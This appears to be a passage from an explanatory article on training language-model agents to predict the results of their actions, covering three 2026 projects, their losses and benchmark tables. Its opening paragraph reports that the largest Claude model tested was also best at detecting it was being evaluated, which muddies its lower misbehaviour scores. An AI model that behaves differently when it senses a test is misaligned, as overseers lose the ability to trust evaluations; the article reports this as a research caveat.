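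A stronger pretrained model may also learn more from the later stages. Kaplan compared four Claude models that entered these stages together. In automated tests, misbehaviour scores (lower is better) fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. According to 机器之心, Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the best at detecting that it was being tested.

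### Training agents to predict what happens next

When a language model works as an agent, it produces a long transcript in which its actions alternate with their results. It might type a command to run a program, and the computer might print that a file is missing. In ordinary RL, the model reads this message before choosing its next command, but training adjusts only the probabilities of the commands. RL of this kind doesn't train the model to predict the message, even though the message shows what the command did.

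Three projects have used these results as training data. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* starts from expert demonstrations. At each point in a demonstration, the model proposes several actions that the expert did not take, and the software carries them out and records what happens. If the task is booking a flight, one action might be to enter an impossible date, and the result is an error message. The model then learns to predict these results, with the loss

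*L* = −Σ log *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*),

where *s* is a written description of the situation, *a* is the action and *s*′ is the description of what follows. This is ordinary next-token prediction on text that the agent caused to exist. Afterwards, the model learns to imitate the expert's actions.

All three models did better on all eight benchmarks when they learned to predict results before imitation than when they trained on imitation alone for the same number of steps. For the 8-billion-parameter model, success in the shopping task was 58.6%, up from 47.3% with imitation alone. On unfamiliar household chores it rose from 63.3% to 78.1%, perhaps because the model had seen what happens after a mistake, which expert demonstrations rarely show. The smallest gains, on answering questions with a search tool, were about one point. When Zhang and colleagues added RL on three of the benchmarks, the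 models that had practised prediction still scored higher.

In a second version of the method, the model sees the results of its own action and the expert's, writes an explanation of why the expert's was better, and learns from that explanation. This version helped more with planning trips under a budget, where the same model's success rate rose from 17.2% to 32.2%. Neither version needs a reward, which is useful on websites that accept a form without showing whether the entries were right.

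*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) criticises next-token prediction for depending on exact wording. Suppose an agent in the household simulation goes to a side table, and the real description lists a mug, a pepper shaker and a tomato. A model that predicts "a tomato, a pepper shaker and a mug" has the right idea but the wrong tokens. In this method, the model first reasons about what will happen and then writes a prediction *ŝ*′. A separate pretrained network *E* turns the prediction and the real result into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the reward is

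*r* = 1 if 1 − cos(*E*(*ŝ*′), *E*(*s*′)) < τ, and 0 otherwise,

where τ is a threshold. GRPO then trains the model to earn this reward. The researchers removed most of the examples that were easy to predict, so that the model would concentrate on the rest.

They compared several training methods on the household simulation and on τ²-Bench, where the model acts as a customer service agent. The figures are average success rates.

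| Training | Household tasks | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Next-token prediction of results | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| RL on predicting results | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| RL on task success | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Next-token prediction, then RL on task success | 80.4% | 40.3% |
| RL on predicting results, then RL on task success | 87.9% | 43.7% |

Learning to predict by RL made the agent better at its tasks even though no reward depended on completing them. Adding this training before ordinary RL raised scores by 6.9 points on the household tasks and 5.7 on customer service. Next-token prediction on the same data made the starting model worse at both. That seems to conflict with the findings of Zhang and colleagues, but they then trained their models to imitate experts, which may have reversed the decline while keeping what the models had learned about results.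 When the researchers reproduced that full method, it reached 83.1% on the household tasks, compared with 82.5% for imitation alone.

The third project found a way to use next-token prediction during RL itself. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. Their loss is

*L* = *L*(GRPO on the agent's commands) + λ *L*(prediction of the terminal's output),

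where the second term is the average cross-entropy per token and λ is 0.05. The model already computes a probability for every token in the transcript, so the extra term needs no further attempts and almost no additional computing power. It also makes failures informative. In one of their set-ups, often fewer than 15% of attempts succeeded, and GRPO learned little from the rest.

Compared with GRPO alone, adding the second term raised the success rate on TerminalBench-2.0, a set of 89 hard tasks, from 2.70% to 5.17% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 5.17% to 10.79% for one with 14 billion. The counts are small (23 successes instead of 12, and 48 instead of 23, with five attempts per task), so the exact ratios are uncertain. The larger model also improved from 60.3% to 65.0% on 100 easier tasks held out from training. A model already trained to imitate about 15,000 expert demonstrations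 gained almost nothing on TerminalBench-2.0 but did improve on the easier tasks.

In *ECHO*, Shrivastava and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the terminal's output in transcripts from a different, stronger agent. The most important result for the by-product claim is that training with GRPO alone raised the smaller model's success on the held-out tasks from 34% to 55% but barely changed its prediction error. With the extra term, the error on those tasks fell from 0.29 to 0.07 per token. Reward made the agent better at choosing commands without making it noticeably better at predicting their output. The measure depends on exact wording, so the agent could have learned something about consequences that it does not capture. Still, the result matches what the experiments on MuZero found in games.

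In one test, the researchers switched off the reward and let a trained agent keep learning from the terminal's output alone. Once they had removed attempts with malformed commands, its success rose by 10 points on unfamiliar Python tasks and by 5.2 on another set. On a third set it fell by 3.9, possibly because the output there contained less information about what the agent should have done. When prediction was weighted too heavily, with λ at 0.2, agents sometimes settled into behaviour that produced predictable output but accomplished nothing. The curious agent had the opposite problem, since it fixated on the random television's unpredictable output.

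### Prediction by RL, and RL with prediction

These methods do not fit cleanly into either reinforcement learning or unsupervised learning. *ECHO* adds a standard prediction objective to an RL algorithm, while *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* uses an RL algorithm to train prediction. In both, the environment supplies the correct answer, so the prediction part is unsupervised, like curiosity, whichever procedure trains it. Kaplan expects the distinction to become even less clear if companies ever agree to limit pretraining loss, because they could then move next-token prediction into the RL stage.

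The mathematical difference between the procedures is small but important. Suppose the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*. Prediction training raises log *p*, and its push on the parameters is

∇ log *p* = (1/*p*) ∇*p*.

In the simplest form of RL, the model samples a token from its probabilities and gets a reward of 1 if the token is correct. If the model gives the correct token probability *p*, the expected reward is *p* and the average gradient is ∇*p*. The gradient from prediction training points in the same direction but is 1/*p* times as large, because prediction training shows the model the correct token every time, while in RL the model has to sample it first. The factor is 2 when the model is right half the time, 20 when it is right 5% of the time, and 100,000 when it is guessing uniformly among 100,000 tokens.

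This also explains why pretraining comes before reward, and when RL is the better way to learn prediction. Once a model is right fairly often, the factor is small, and RL can reward every wording with the right meaning. But the network that compares meanings in that method is pretrained on text, so even this form of RL relies on earlier unsupervised learning.

### What this means for the emergence view

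The breakthrough in language came from text prediction, as proponents of the direct view expected, rather than from model-based RL. The RL that followed was also mostly model-free. GRPO, for example, trains no separate world model.

The emergence view is more plausible as an account of future progress. Text on the web seldom records what happened after each of many wrong commands. An agent produces such records as it works, and as it improves it reaches situations that no earlier data covered. Silver and Sutton expected such experience to replace human data as the main source of progress. In these experiments it supplements human data instead, because the models needed pretraining on text before they could act sensibly enough to collect useful experience.

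The three projects also give the research claim some support. Their designers wanted better agents, found that reward left most of the transcript unused, and developed new ways to learn from it without labels. However, two of the three projects took their basic objective, next-token prediction, from language modelling. The agents used what they learned only to choose better actions, and did not search through predicted futures as MuZero does.

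So far this evidence comes from models with at most 70 billion parameters, and mostly 14 billion or fewer, in text environments. A terminal reports the result of a command in words and numbers that people designed to be informative. A kitchen robot that knocks over a cup gets only camera images and sensor readings, and has to work out which parts of them its action caused.
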